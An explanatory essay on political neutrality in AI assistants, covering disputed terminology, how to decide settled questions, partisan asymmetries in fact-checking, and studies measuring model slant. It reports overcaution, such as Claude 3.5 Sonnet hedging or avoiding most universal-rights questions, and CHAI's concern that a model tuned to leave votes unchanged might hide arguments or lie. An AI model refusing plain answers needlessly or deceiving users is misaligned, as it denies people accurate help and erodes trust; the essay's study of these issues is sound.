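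If the assistant repeats the user's word, two neighbours who use different terms to ask about the same bill will get different terms back, one reading about "illegal immigrants" and the other about "undocumented immigrants". This may do little harm if the rest of the answer is the same. *Framing the Narrative* suggests that the rest will often differ too, although the choice of term changed the models' answers least on immigration. The risk looks much greater on Gaza. Repeating the user's word also doesn't settle which term to use when the user avoids both, or when people on both sides will read the same document.

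A developer could combine these remedies by having the assistant use the longer description by default, mention both short terms once, and keep the user's own word in speeches or letters written in the user's name. Someone would still have to choose the default for each disputed subject.

### Neutral words that become partisan

The choice of words also goes out of date. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had a Project on Social Security Privatization, which argued that workers should be able to invest part of their pension contributions. In 2002 Cato renamed it the Project on Social Security Choice. By 2005, Gentzkow and Shapiro's list of phrases had "personal account" as strongly Republican and "private account" as strongly Democratic. Supporters of the policy had moved away from the language of privatisation, and their opponents were using it against them.

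"Kiev" was the usual English spelling for the capital of Ukraine until the late 2010s, and most people who wrote it meant nothing political. The Ukrainian government campaigned for "Kyiv", which follows the Ukrainian name rather than the Russian one, and the Associated Press switched in 2019. *Framing the Narrative* uses "the Kiev regime" as an example of wording hostile to Ukraine. If a model is trained on decades of newspapers, its training data includes many articles that use the old spelling with no such intent.

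Keeping an old name can become partisan too. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the US government to call the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America. The Associated Press kept the older name while acknowledging the new one, and the White House barred AP reporters from some events. A month earlier, the AP stylebook's entry had been uncontroversial. A developer that wants to sell to the US government and also has users in Mexico can't avoid such disputes by consistently following one style guide.

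### Words that more people accept

"There are no neutral words" could mean that for every disputed subject, each available term will strike somebody as slanted. That is probably true of the fiercest disputes, if one dissenter is enough. But the wording experiments don't show this, because they find different reactions to particular pairs of terms, and both sides might accept a third. Some rival labels also make little difference, such as "foreign aid" and "assistance to other countries".

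The evidence better supports the weaker claim that some words are more widely accepted than others. Developers could measure acceptance directly with maximum equal approval, the standard that CHAI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* proposes for whole answers. (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley.) They would ask people on each side whether a term is fair, and choose the one with the highest approval that both sides reach. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two sides' approval rates, a term's score is

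$$\min(a_1,a_2).$$

Suppose 85% of the licence bill's supporters and 25% of its opponents accept "undocumented immigrants", 20% of supporters and 90% of opponents accept "illegal immigrants", and 60% of supporters and 65% of opponents accept "people living in the country without legal permission". If each term's score is the lower of its two percentages, the scores are 25, 20 and 60, so the longest description is clearly the best of the three. It still isn't completely neutral, because 40% of supporters and 35% of opponents object to it. The best available name for the islands might score far lower.

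The developer would also have to repeat the survey as usage changes, and the result depends on who is asked. A poll of only the voters who support or oppose the bill would leave out the immigrants themselves, who can't vote on the bill and may dislike all three terms.

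## Who decides that a question is settled, and facts that favour one side

Before a developer can ask both sides whether a term is fair, it has to decide that the question has two sides worth asking. Every even-handed policy requires this decision, because the assistant gives one answer to questions it treats as settled and several views on questions it treats as contested. Mistakes in either direction do harm. Presenting two sides on whether vaccines cause autism makes a false claim look respectable, while giving only one answer on whether to cap rents takes a side in an unresolved dispute.

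OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sorts questions mostly by subject. It treats "Is the Earth flat?" as factual, so the assistant should follow the strongest scientific evidence. On moral questions, the assistant should not give a verdict unless they concern violations of fundamental rights. Where there is no moral ambiguity or "valid opposing perspective", it should answer plainly and avoid "false neutrality". The examples include whether tall people should be allowed to play sports and whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day. For the second, OpenAI approves of a reply that begins "Absolutely!" and objects to one that turns to the nation's history and its marginalized communities, though some Americans would consider the Independence Day question contested.

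Anthropic asks its models to be balanced by default on "controversial topics", which requires deciding which topics are controversial. The model often has to decide this itself, in the middle of a conversation.

### Tests that give different results

Teachers also have to decide which questions to treat as settled, and philosophers of education have long argued about how to do it. The obvious tests can give conflicting results for a single question, such as "Is genetically modified food safe to eat?"

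A user might ask an assistant whether approved genetically modified foods are safe to eat. If a question is settled when experts agree, the assistant should say yes, because major scientific academies have found no evidence that these foods are riskier than conventional ones. If a question is contested when many people disagree about it, the assistant should give several views, because a large part of the public in many countries thinks these foods are harmful. A developer could instead have the assistant answer questions of fact and give several views on questions of value, but the assistant would then have to split this question in two. How often the foods make people ill is a matter of fact, but "safe" means that the risk is low enough to accept, and people differ about how low that is.

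Each test also has results few developers would want. Counting any disagreement would make the Holocaust a contested question, because some people deny it. Relying on experts works poorly for moral questions, since people don't agree on who the experts are. Separating facts from values puts slavery in the same group as euthanasia, so OpenAI needs its exception for fundamental rights.

In 2008 the philosopher Michael Hand proposed a single test for questions of fact and questions of value, and he defended it again in *Revisited* (2025). Under this test, a teacher should present a question as controversial only when people can hold opposing views on it without going against reason. That makes it settled both that the Holocaust happened and that slavery is wrong. But somebody has to judge which views go against reason, and many people on each side of the abortion debate would say that the other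 side's views do.

Philosopher of education Emily Robertson uses several conditions to judge whether an issue is controversial, including whether it is a matter of public concern and whether people are emotionally invested in it. According to the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, she distinguishes disputes that divide experts from much of the public from disputes among experts alone. Genetically modified food is a dispute of the first kind, so an assistant could give the experts' answer and explain why many people doubt it. This seems better than giving the answer alone or a balanced list of views.

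Sætra (2019), in *Teaching Controversial Issues*, argues that the debate over criteria rests on false assumptions and takes a pragmatic view instead. A teacher who knows the class may manage without a fixed criterion. An assistant could also judge case by case, but its users wouldn't know in advance which questions it would answer, and critics would have no rule to hold the developer to.

### The regress

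Suppose a developer treats a question as settled when experts agree. A user who distrusts public health agencies objects that this test favours people who trust experts. The developer then needs a reason for relying on experts rather than opinion polls. If that reason also has to be neutral, the developer needs another rule to show that it is, and somebody will dispute that rule too. The developer must either stop at a rule that some people reject or keep justifying rules forever.

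It could try to stop the regress by consulting only reasonable people. In *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, Tillson (2023) discusses a similar proposal for schools, which would limit Hand's test to what politically reasonable citizens can accept. Tillson argues that the proposal either has absurd consequences or undermines itself in trying to avoid them. Suppose some otherwise reasonable parents deny that vaccines work. If their objection counts, the school can't teach that vaccines work. If the school ignores the objection because it goes against the evidence, the school is already using the test it was supposed to ask the parents to accept.

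A rule for deciding which questions are settled can be defensible and public without being neutral. Criminal courts convict only when guilt is beyond reasonable doubt. This standard reflects a judgement that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one, and people disagree about how much worse. But both lawyers know the standard before the trial, and legislators can debate it openly. A developer could similarly publish its test, examples of how it sorted particular questions, and its reasons. OpenAI says it wrote its Model Spec partly because "a clear public framework" is needed. Its Independence Day example is public, so people who think OpenAI sorted it wrongly can object.

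This reply escapes the regress by giving up the demand that every justification be neutral, so it concedes that complete neutrality is impossible. Publication alone isn't enough either, because a government could openly list its own innocence of a massacre as a settled question. People who dislike a verdict need to be able to check the reasons for it. That is fairly easy for genetically modified food, where they can read the safety research. It is harder for slavery because the reasons are moral, although almost everyone now accepts them.

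### How ten models sorted questions

Fisher and colleagues tested how ten models handle seven kinds of political question. They decided beforehand how a model should respond to each kind, mostly by following their decision tree. The tree first separates requests for information from requests for opinions. Its later steps depend on whether people dispute the matter, whether the user demands a particular viewpoint, whether the user is asking in good faith, and whether a balanced overview is feasible.

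The 44 voting questions came from three official American websites. For universal rights, the researchers turned 48 statements based on the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights into requests for an opinion. They took 30 harmful political requests from a safety dataset, and 150 political opinion questions from an online political test and two collections of debate topics. They repeated the opinion questions with an instruction to answer as a Republican or a Democrat. For 17 American conspiracy theories, they used good-faith questions, which asked for the evidence or for the arguments on each side, and bad-faith questions, which assumed that the theory was true, as in "How much longer can they keep [it] a secret?"

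For five of the models, these percentages of replies matched the response that the researchers wanted:

| Question type | Response wanted | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | Plain answer | 89% | 93% | 70% | 91% | 91% |
| Universal rights | Plain answer | 65% | 8% | 54% | 21% | 77% |
| Harmful requests | Refusal | 100% | 93% | 90% | 17% | 30% |
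| Political opinion | Several views | 99% | 98% | 98% | 69% | 97% |
| Opinion from a set viewpoint | One view, labelled as such | 84% | 100% | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Conspiracy, good faith | Several views | 82% | 29% | 41% | 41% | 71% |
| Conspiracy, bad faith | Refusal or avoidance | 0% | 18% | 12% | 76% | 0% |

Most of these models gave several views on ordinary political questions, as the researchers wanted. They did much worse on questions about universal rights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several views on 68.8% of those questions, avoided 16.7%, and answered only 8.3% plainly. DeepSeek R1 gave several views on 77.1%. Fisher and colleagues think Claude's caution probably comes from Anthropic's emphasis on safety in training. R1 and Qwen 2.5 seldom refused harmful requests outright, but avoided about two thirds of them by giving a related reply.

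GPT-4o, one of the models tested, sorted the replies into categories, and its labels are rough. Two people checked 15 replies of each kind and agreed with the labels 75% of the time on average, but only 50% of the time on universal rights. All ten models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones have replaced them, so the results don't show how current models sort questions.

The researchers' answer key also reflects a decision about which questions are settled, and they call the key subjective. It treats the declaration's rights as settled. Few people would dispute the ban on slavery in Article 4, but Article 24 includes paid holidays and Article 25 includes housing and medical care, and Americans disagree about whether these are rights. A model that gave several views on paid holidays was marked wrong under this key, though it would have been marked right if the test were whether the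 public disagrees.

Their tree also gives climate change as an example of "contested or debated facts", so a sincere question about its causes could get several views. Under OpenAI's rule for factual questions, the assistant would emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support. A poor match with the key can therefore mean that a model hedges on settled questions, or only that its developer uses a different standard for which questions are settled.

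### Equal treatment of parties and of evidence

Even if everyone agreed on the sorting, the answers to settled questions might please one party more than the other. Suppose users ask an assistant to check 100 claims from each of two parties, and 30 of the Red Party's claims are false but only 15 of the Blue Party's. An assistant that makes no mistakes will reject twice as many Red claims as Blue ones. In general, if a share $f$ of a party's claims are false, and the assistant rejects a share $h$ of the false claims and a share $w$ of the true ones, it rejects

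$$fh+(1-f)w$$

of that party's claims. With no mistakes, $h$ is 1 and $w$ is 0, so the rates are 30% and 15%. To make them equal, the assistant could accept half of the Red Party's false claims, or reject 15 of the Blue Party's 85 true ones. Either way, it would be treating the parties equally by treating the evidence unequally.

The US order on government purchases requires both truth and neutrality. A model can meet both requirements if neutrality means applying the same standard of evidence to everyone, but it can't always do so if it means correcting each party equally often.

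Researchers have found such a difference between the parties on American social media. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 presidential election. According to Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing*, Trump's supporters were 4.4 times as likely as Biden's to be suspended. They also shared significantly more links to untrustworthy news sites, even when an all-Republican panel rated the sites. Other datasets covering 16 countries showed similar patterns.

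Mosleh and colleagues argue that a policy with no political bias could therefore produce unequal suspensions. A biased policy could also have produced them, so a count of suspensions can't show whether Twitter's policy was biased.

Critics can reply that fact-checkers and academics lean left and that a site's reputation doesn't show whether a particular post is false. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) addresses both points with data from Community Notes, a system in which users of X (formerly Twitter) write corrections to one another's posts. A note counts as helpful only if people who usually disagree with each other approve of it. Of 19,569 helpful notes on English-language posts from January 2023 to June 2024, about 70% corrected Republicans, 2.3 times as many as corrected Democrats.

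Democrats wrote the larger share of posts in a random sample, so Republicans didn't receive more notes simply because they posted more. An excess of Democrats among the note-writers probably doesn't explain the difference either. It could raise Republicans' share of *proposed* notes, but the need for approval from both sides should then make their share of helpful notes lower. Their share instead rose from 60% of proposed notes to 70% of helpful ones.

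Chatbots have since shown a similar pattern. *@Grok Is This True?* analyses about 1.67 million fact-checking requests that people on X sent to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Both chatbots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often, although xAI had promoted Grok as an "anti-woke" alternative. But the two agreed on only 52.6% of the posts they both rated. On 100 posts, each agreed with human fact-checkers just over half the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64% of the time. Because individual verdicts varied this much, the overall partisan difference is more reliable than any one of them.

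The reason for the gap is less certain. Clemm von Hohenberg (2023), in *Truth and Bias, Left and Right*, drew 80 political news items at random from Google News and fact-checking sites, then had 1,393 Americans rate the accuracy of some of them from 0 to 6. He estimated that extremely liberal people rated true items 1.13 points higher than false ones, compared with 0.6 points for extremely conservative people. However, the false items suited conservative beliefs more often than the true ones did. When he balanced the items politically, the difference between liberals and conservatives tended to disappear. In the unbalanced sample, liberals were also more likely than conservatives to believe items because they suited their politics.

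Conservatives may therefore face more tempting falsehoods without being more gullible, though people who make up news may also be responding to demand. *How media competition fuels the spread of misinformation* describes a mathematical model in which the less popular side uses misinformation more. If the model is right, the imbalance could reverse when the parties' relative popularity changes. These explanations are a reason for developers not to build any fixed expectation about the parties into an assistant, which should check each claim regardless of who made it.

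### Training for truth

Training a model to favour true statements can also change which political opinions it favours. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They trained reward models, which score replies during post-training, to score true statements above false ones. They used base models of three sizes and four datasets, covering science, facts drawn from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and basic everyday facts. The trained models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. The left-leaning statements got higher scores on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and size. Larger models usually leaned further left.

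The cause of this lean is still unknown. Fulay and colleagues first considered political material in the training data, but it made up at most about 2% of any dataset, and the lean remained after they removed it. They also considered whether false statements and right-leaning ones share some feature of style, such as more negative words. A simple model that used only three-word sequences showed a similar lean on one of the four datasets, which contained everyday facts written by other AI models, but not on the other three.

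Hagendorff (2025) cites these results in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* to argue that any honest and harmless model must lean left. He reasons that an honest model rejects false claims about climate change and vaccines, and that such claims are more common on the far right. He suggests that models trained to be truthful lean left because the scientific consensus on such issues matches liberal positions.

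Fulay and colleagues' figures give that explanation little support. Their truth-trained models leaned only slightly further left on climate change than on the average topic, but much further left on labour unions. On the death penalty and taxes, they favoured the right. No dataset of scientific facts can show whether executions are just, so these models must have learned something besides accuracy. Perhaps they learned which opinions tend to appear in the same kinds of writing as accurate claims. The experiment used fairly small models and statements that GPT-3.5 had written, so it is also weak evidence of how large the effect is in a modern assistant.

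Hagendorff's argument about harmlessness is stronger, but it isn't about truth. He points out that developers train models to avoid harm and be fair, which liberals tend to emphasise, but don't train them to honour loyalty, authority or tradition, which conservatives also care about. That could well make models lean left, but the lean would come from the developers' choice of values. A developer that chose other values could build an equally accurate model with different politics.

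### Inconvenient facts and the policies people draw from them

Hagendorff's examples are facts that are awkward for the right, but an honest assistant will also disappoint people on the left. For example, opponents of nuclear power are often on the left, and nuclear plants have caused far fewer deaths than coal for the same amount of electricity.

In some disputes, there are facts that weaken each side's case. Very few Americans vote by impersonating someone else, which undercuts a common argument for strict voter ID laws. But the best evidence so far suggests these laws have had little effect on overall turnout, which undercuts a common argument against them. An assistant that gave only one of these findings would be accurate but one-sided.

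Nobody can tell from a list like this which side the facts contradict more often, because whoever writes the list can add examples to either side. Renault and colleagues avoid that problem by counting every helpful note in the period they studied, but their ratio describes posts on X at that time, not facts in general.

People can accept these facts and still disagree about policy. Someone can accept that humans are warming the planet and oppose a carbon tax because it would raise poor families' heating bills. A supporter of voter ID laws can accept that impersonation is rare and still want the laws because they might increase trust in election results. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a contributor to the forum LessWrong proposed that models should separate empirical claims from value judgements instead of simply presenting "both sides". This resembles the conditional advice that Schurz wants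 scientists to give. OpenAI lets its assistant explain that a theory has no supporting evidence, but doesn't let it try to persuade the user to give the theory up.

Separating questions of fact from questions of policy removes much of the conflict between accuracy and even-handedness. The assistant can give everyone the same account of how the climate is changing and then set out several views on what to do about it. A conservative may dislike the facts but still find the case against a carbon tax fairly stated.

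Some conflict remains because a few partisan positions are factual claims. If a user asks whether Trump really won the 2020 election, the assistant has to say that Biden won, because it can't treat the claim as a value that the user is entitled to hold. Many of Trump's supporters will take this as siding against them.

Facts also change people's minds about policies. Suppose learning how rare voter impersonation is turns some people against voter ID laws, while learning about the laws' effect on turnout wins others over. If the first group is larger, an assistant that states both facts accurately will reduce support for the laws. It could avoid this only by withholding something true.

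Claims with moderately strong evidence leave more room for unfairness. The finding about turnout is less certain than the finding that humans are warming the planet, so the assistant should express more doubt about it. But suppose the evidence for two claims is equally strong, and the assistant writes "research shows" for the claim liberals like and "some studies suggest" for the one conservatives like. Both sentences could be true, but the assistant would still be favouring liberals.

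A reviewer could check an assistant for bias by inventing two studies with identical methods and opposite results, then seeing whether the assistant described them with equal confidence. The subject would need to have little earlier research, because otherwise one result might be more surprising and deserve more doubt. An assistant that passed many such checks might still correct one party twice as often as the other, but that ratio alone would not be evidence of bias.

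## How close models come to neutrality and how this is measured

Other measures of slant are as hard to interpret as a count of corrections. Each needs a zero point, the result a neutral assistant would get, and researchers have used at least five different zero points. An assistant can be neutral by one of these standards and far from neutral by another.

### Choosing a zero point

Suppose a country is debating whether to lower its voting age to 16, and 70% of its adults are against the change.

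Researchers can give an assistant a political questionnaire and treat the middle of the scale as neutral. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports such a test on seven chatbots, and the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes one that used statements from Danish candidate tests. But the middle depends on which statements the questionnaire includes. An assistant that agrees with "Sixteen-year-olds should vote in local elections" might disagree with "Fourteen-year-olds should vote in every election", so replacing the first statement with the second could change its score without any change in the assistant.

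Researchers can also measure a model's bias as its distance from public opinion. If 30% of a country supported votes at 16, an assistant that backed the change in 30% of its answers would match public opinion exactly. But it would also tell 70% of users that the change is a bad idea, and it would need different answers in a neighbouring country where opinion differed. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that researchers who compare models with the midpoint of a questionnaire or the spread of public opinion don't argue that either is neutral.

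In a swap test, a score of zero means the assistant helps equally well with mirrored requests, such as a speech for letting 16-year-olds vote and a speech against it. However, an assistant could write both speeches equally well and still favour one side when a user asks for an overview.

Researchers can also ask readers which party an answer seems to favour, and count "neither" as zero bias. A refusal might score very well on this measure. Readers with strong opinions tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against them, so the two sides may disagree about which answers are neutral.

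The remaining option is to ask people on each side whether they approve of an answer, and to treat equal approval as zero.

CHAI objects to requiring that an assistant leave people's votes unchanged. It describes an experiment from early 2024 in which talking about politics with several models made people up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, although nobody had told the models to persuade. A developer could keep adjusting a model until such shifts disappeared, but CHAI argues that the model would then try to stop users from changing their minds, by hiding good arguments or even lying.

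### Maximum equal approval

Equal approval is a poor target on its own, because both sides might dislike an answer equally. Maximum equal approval, the standard CHAI proposed, also requires approval to be as high as possible.

Stray and colleagues define it in two steps. They first discard any answer that one side likes less than some alternative, if the other side doesn't like it more than that alternative. The answers that survive form the Pareto frontier, $\mathcal P$. If $s_1(y)$ and $s_2(y)$ are the two sides' approval scores for an answer $y$, the neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap:

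$$\arg\min_{y\in\mathcal P}|s_1(y)-s_2(y)|.$$

Suppose supporters and opponents of changing the voting age score three answers at (0.80, 0.40), (0.65, 0.63) and (0.50, 0.50). The third answer scores the same with both groups, but both prefer the second, so the third is not on the frontier. The first two are on the frontier because supporters prefer the first and opponents prefer the second. The second is selected because the gap between its scores is 0.02, compared with 0.40 for the first.

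The rule used for the licence bill's terms, which picks the answer with the highest approval from its less satisfied side, gives the same winner here. The two rules can disagree when there are few answers to choose from. If two answers have approval of (0.55, 0.60) and (0.70, 0.57), the first has the smaller gap, but the second has higher approval from its less satisfied side, at 0.57 compared with 0.55. Stray and colleagues tried both rules on their data and got similar results. In theory, if rewording can change approval smoothly and each side likes some answers more than the other side does, exactly one point on the frontier has equal approval, and both rules choose it.

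Stray and colleagues defend equal approval as a standard for neutrality by arguing, from research on mediation, that the purpose of neutrality is to keep the trust of both sides so that opponents can share a source of information. People who think an assistant should help the weaker side won't accept that purpose. Stray and colleagues reply that equal approval already gives a small minority as much weight as the majority, and that people often dispute which side has more power.

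Approval also differs from truth. Stray and colleagues expect readers to penalise misleading arguments, which would push assistants towards accuracy, but they leave this for later research. Their study covers disputes about values, such as whether to tax carbon, rather than questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. The standard seems unsuitable for settled facts, since a correct answer about who won an election might get very little approval from the losing side.

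Someone also has to decide which positions count as sides. Stray and colleagues suggest a clustering method that selects positions according to how many people hold them. If an answer has room for $k$ positions, the method guarantees representation to any sufficiently like-minded group that makes up at least $1/k$ of the population, or 20% when there is room for five. This rule is more exact than asking for "reasonable" or "significant" views, but the developer still has to choose $k$ and decide how alike a group's opinions must be.

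### What 7,434 Americans approved of

Stray and colleagues tested the standard on 20 disputed American issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. They took ten questions on each issue from Reddit posts, ranging from strongly in favour of a policy to strongly against it. Five models answered every question with minimal instructions. One of them, GPT 5.4, also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer to every question, bringing the total to 1,600 answers. Each balanced answer had a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs.

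The 7,434 participants each stated their own position on four of the issues and rated one answer about each, without knowing which model had written it. The researchers converted ratings of "I approve of this AI response" to a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). These are the averages, with the share of issues on which each kind of answer came closest to maximum equal approval:

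| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Best on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% of issues |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT 5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT 5.4, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT 5.4, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT 5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

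Both sides scored the balanced answers almost equally, and each side scored them only 0.06 points lower than an answer that argued for that side. When participants rated whether an answer was fair, the drop was 2% or less. People who disagree about a policy can therefore agree fairly well about what a good answer looks like. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides.

On some issues, approval fell when the answer was balanced rather than one-sided. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' approval fell by 14% on moving police funding to social services. Some participants objected to any mention of the other side. One wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin".

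Grok's default answers had the same small gap as the balanced ones, but both sides liked them less. They reached the frontier on only one issue in 20, much like the answer at (0.50, 0.50) in the example. Grok's slants also offset each other in the average, since its answers appealed more to liberals on abortion and affirmative action and more to conservatives on deportation and transgender athletes. The other four models' defaults appealed more to liberals overall, though most defaults appealed more to conservatives on school vouchers and on legal protection for hate speech.

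Participants liked answers to emotionally or politically charged questions less than answers to neutral ones. A test that asks only calm, carefully worded questions may therefore make a model look better than it would to someone angry about an issue.

### When developers grade themselves

OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation of political bias uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranges from charged liberal to charged conservative. A GPT-5 model grades each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason. A score of 0 means the grader found none of them. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed any sign of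 political bias.

The second figure is low partly because most people don't ask ChatGPT about politics. If one answer in 1,000 dealt with a political dispute, a rate of 0.01% among all answers could mean 10% among the political ones.

Anthropic's November 2025 test of political even-handedness used 1,350 pairs of mirrored requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies. Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"* reports scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for two Claude models, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. These models are now old. Anthropic acknowledged that there is no agreed definition of political bias and no agreed way to measure it.

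Stray and colleagues criticise the developers' tests for using opaque methods, measuring only an American liberal-conservative slant, not using human raters, and leaving words such as "bias" and "balance" vague. A developer also decides what counts as neutral in its own test and can train a model to do well on it. If the developer uses one of its own models as the grader, that model may share the blind spots of the model being tested.

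Anthropic has a partial answer to the concern that its test favors its own models. It published the test on GitHub, so outsiders can rerun it, and two rivals scored higher than its own models. It also had OpenAI's GPT-5 grade a sample of the response pairs. Anthropic reports that the graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Claude gave lower scores to some pairs that GPT-5 accepted as even-handed, in which both sides got helpful answers but one answer had noticeably better arguments or evidence. Claude's stricter grading may therefore partly explain Llama 4's low score.

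A second model can't fully replace human graders. Two models trained on similar text could agree with each other and still miss what a conservative or a socialist would notice, as Harding's argument about shared distortions implies. Having people from both sides grade a sample of the same pairs would answer the critics better.

Developers also have an advantage over outside researchers because they can test a model before release and examine how the finished product behaves in real conversations, which outsiders usually can't see.

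### What outsiders found

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) measured perceived slant by asking more than 10,000 Americans to read models' answers to 30 political questions and judge which party the answers favoured. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning left, though Republicans saw a stronger lean. Because Democrats also saw a left lean, conservatives' suspicion of AI companies can't fully explain the result.

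*The Washington Post* sorted models' answers by the arguments they contained. It used developer interfaces with no personalisation and limited answers to 30 words, according to AInauten News' *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026). The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Gab's Arya in 50%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43%, Grok 4.3 in 40% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7%. Gemini's other answers all gave both sides. These percentages would all fit a test of 30 questions, in which one answer would change a model's score by more than three percentage points.

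Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* describes Grok and Gemini as by far the most balanced models, but Grok is balanced only on average. It gave one-sided answers 73% of the time, with 40% of all its answers leaning left and 33% leaning right. Claude gave one-sided answers only 43% of the time, but they all leaned left. Grok is closer to neutral if neutrality means equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning answers, while Claude is closer if it means giving both sides each time.

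Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, tested six models before Sweden's election in September 2026. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and opinion pieces, and three ways of framing each request. Gemini 2.5 Flash then sorted about 146,000 usable texts into refusals and five categories, from wholly in favour of a proposal (+2) to wholly against it (−2). For example, Grok 4.3's texts about a third legal gender included 11 at +2, one at +1, 25 at 0, 17 at −1 and 20 at −2, for an average of

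$$\frac{2(11)+1-17-2(20)}{74}\approx-0.46.$$

The other five models averaged +0.83. Grok's responses also favored requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, and several tougher criminal penalties, more than the other models' responses did. When the request took no explicit side, OpenAI's model produced mostly balanced text on 77 of the 107 proposals, and Grok did so on 9.

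These figures need some caution, partly because people have not yet finished checking the grader's work. The researchers also classed as neutral a request for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already invites one side of the argument. This may help explain why no model wrote mostly negative text about any proposal in the neutral condition.

All six models came closest to the Social Democrats, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) quotes Bruinsma as saying that one can't conclude that the models support any party. The distances are also a weak measure of support because the parties' positions came from voting-advice websites, which placed each party at −2, −1, +1 or +2 on a proposal, never at 0. A model that wrote perfectly balanced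 text about everything would therefore be closest to the party with the mildest positions.

In October 2026 Convovo, a research and design studio, asked two models whom to vote for in American midterm races and told them, "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) gives the full counts for 479 races, each asked about three times. GPT-6.1 Sol named a Democrat or a Republican 1,111 times and chose the Democrat in 97.4% of those answers. Grok 4.7 did so 1,038 times and chose the Republican in 91.7%. These percentages omit refusals, which made up 22% of GPT's 1,437 answers and 26% of Grok's.

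The models' picks often went against local opinion. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, while Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. Both models could search the web, but they used different sources. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026), Grok's searches turned up a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers, while GPT relied on Wikipedia and on news outlets that have content partnerships with OpenAI.

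### Why the tests disagree

A reader could use these results to call almost any model balanced or biased:

| Test | OpenAI's model | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored requests | 89% of pairs even-handed (GPT-5) | 96% (Grok 4) |
| 30-word answers | 80% left only (GPT-5.5) | 40% left only, 33% right only (Grok 4.3) |
| Approval by both sides | Liberals higher by 0.12 (GPT 5.4) | Liberals higher by 0.01 (Grok 4.1) |
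| Swedish writing tasks | Mostly balanced on 77 of 107 issues (GPT Chat Latest) | On 9 of 107 (Grok 4.3) |
| Forced choice of candidate | 97% Democrats (GPT-6.1 Sol) | 92% Republicans (Grok 4.7) |

Some of the variation may come from changes between versions, but the tasks also differ. A 30-word answer may have room for only one argument, while a Swedish policy memo has room for several. A forced choice leaves no room for balance, and it shows the direction of a preference but not its strength. A model that slightly prefers one party in every race can pick that party's candidate nearly every time, just as a model at temperature zero always picks the most likely word.

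The choice of topics affects the averages too. NewsTimes' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI in which Grok's biased answers mostly favoured the right, whereas *The Washington Post* found slightly more left-only answers than right-only ones. The tests agree more on single topics. Grok took a right-leaning position on transgender rights in the *Post*'s test, leaned conservative on gender in Sweden, and pleased conservatives more on transgender athletes in the approval study. A test with many questions about gender would therefore make Grok look conservative, while one with many about abortion might make it look liberal.

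Neutrality scores also depend on the grader, as Llama 4's score suggests. Readers can also approve of an answer that a grading model would rate as one-sided, or dislike one that it would rate as balanced.

Finally, most people don't use models through a developer interface. OpenAI said that Convovo's test didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT, and 林 reports that the ChatGPT and Grok apps both refused to answer the same question. Models tested through a developer interface may also be following added instructions, since each request to Grok included about 1,240 extra tokens that the researchers could neither read nor remove. The results still matter to people who use other companies' products built on these interfaces.

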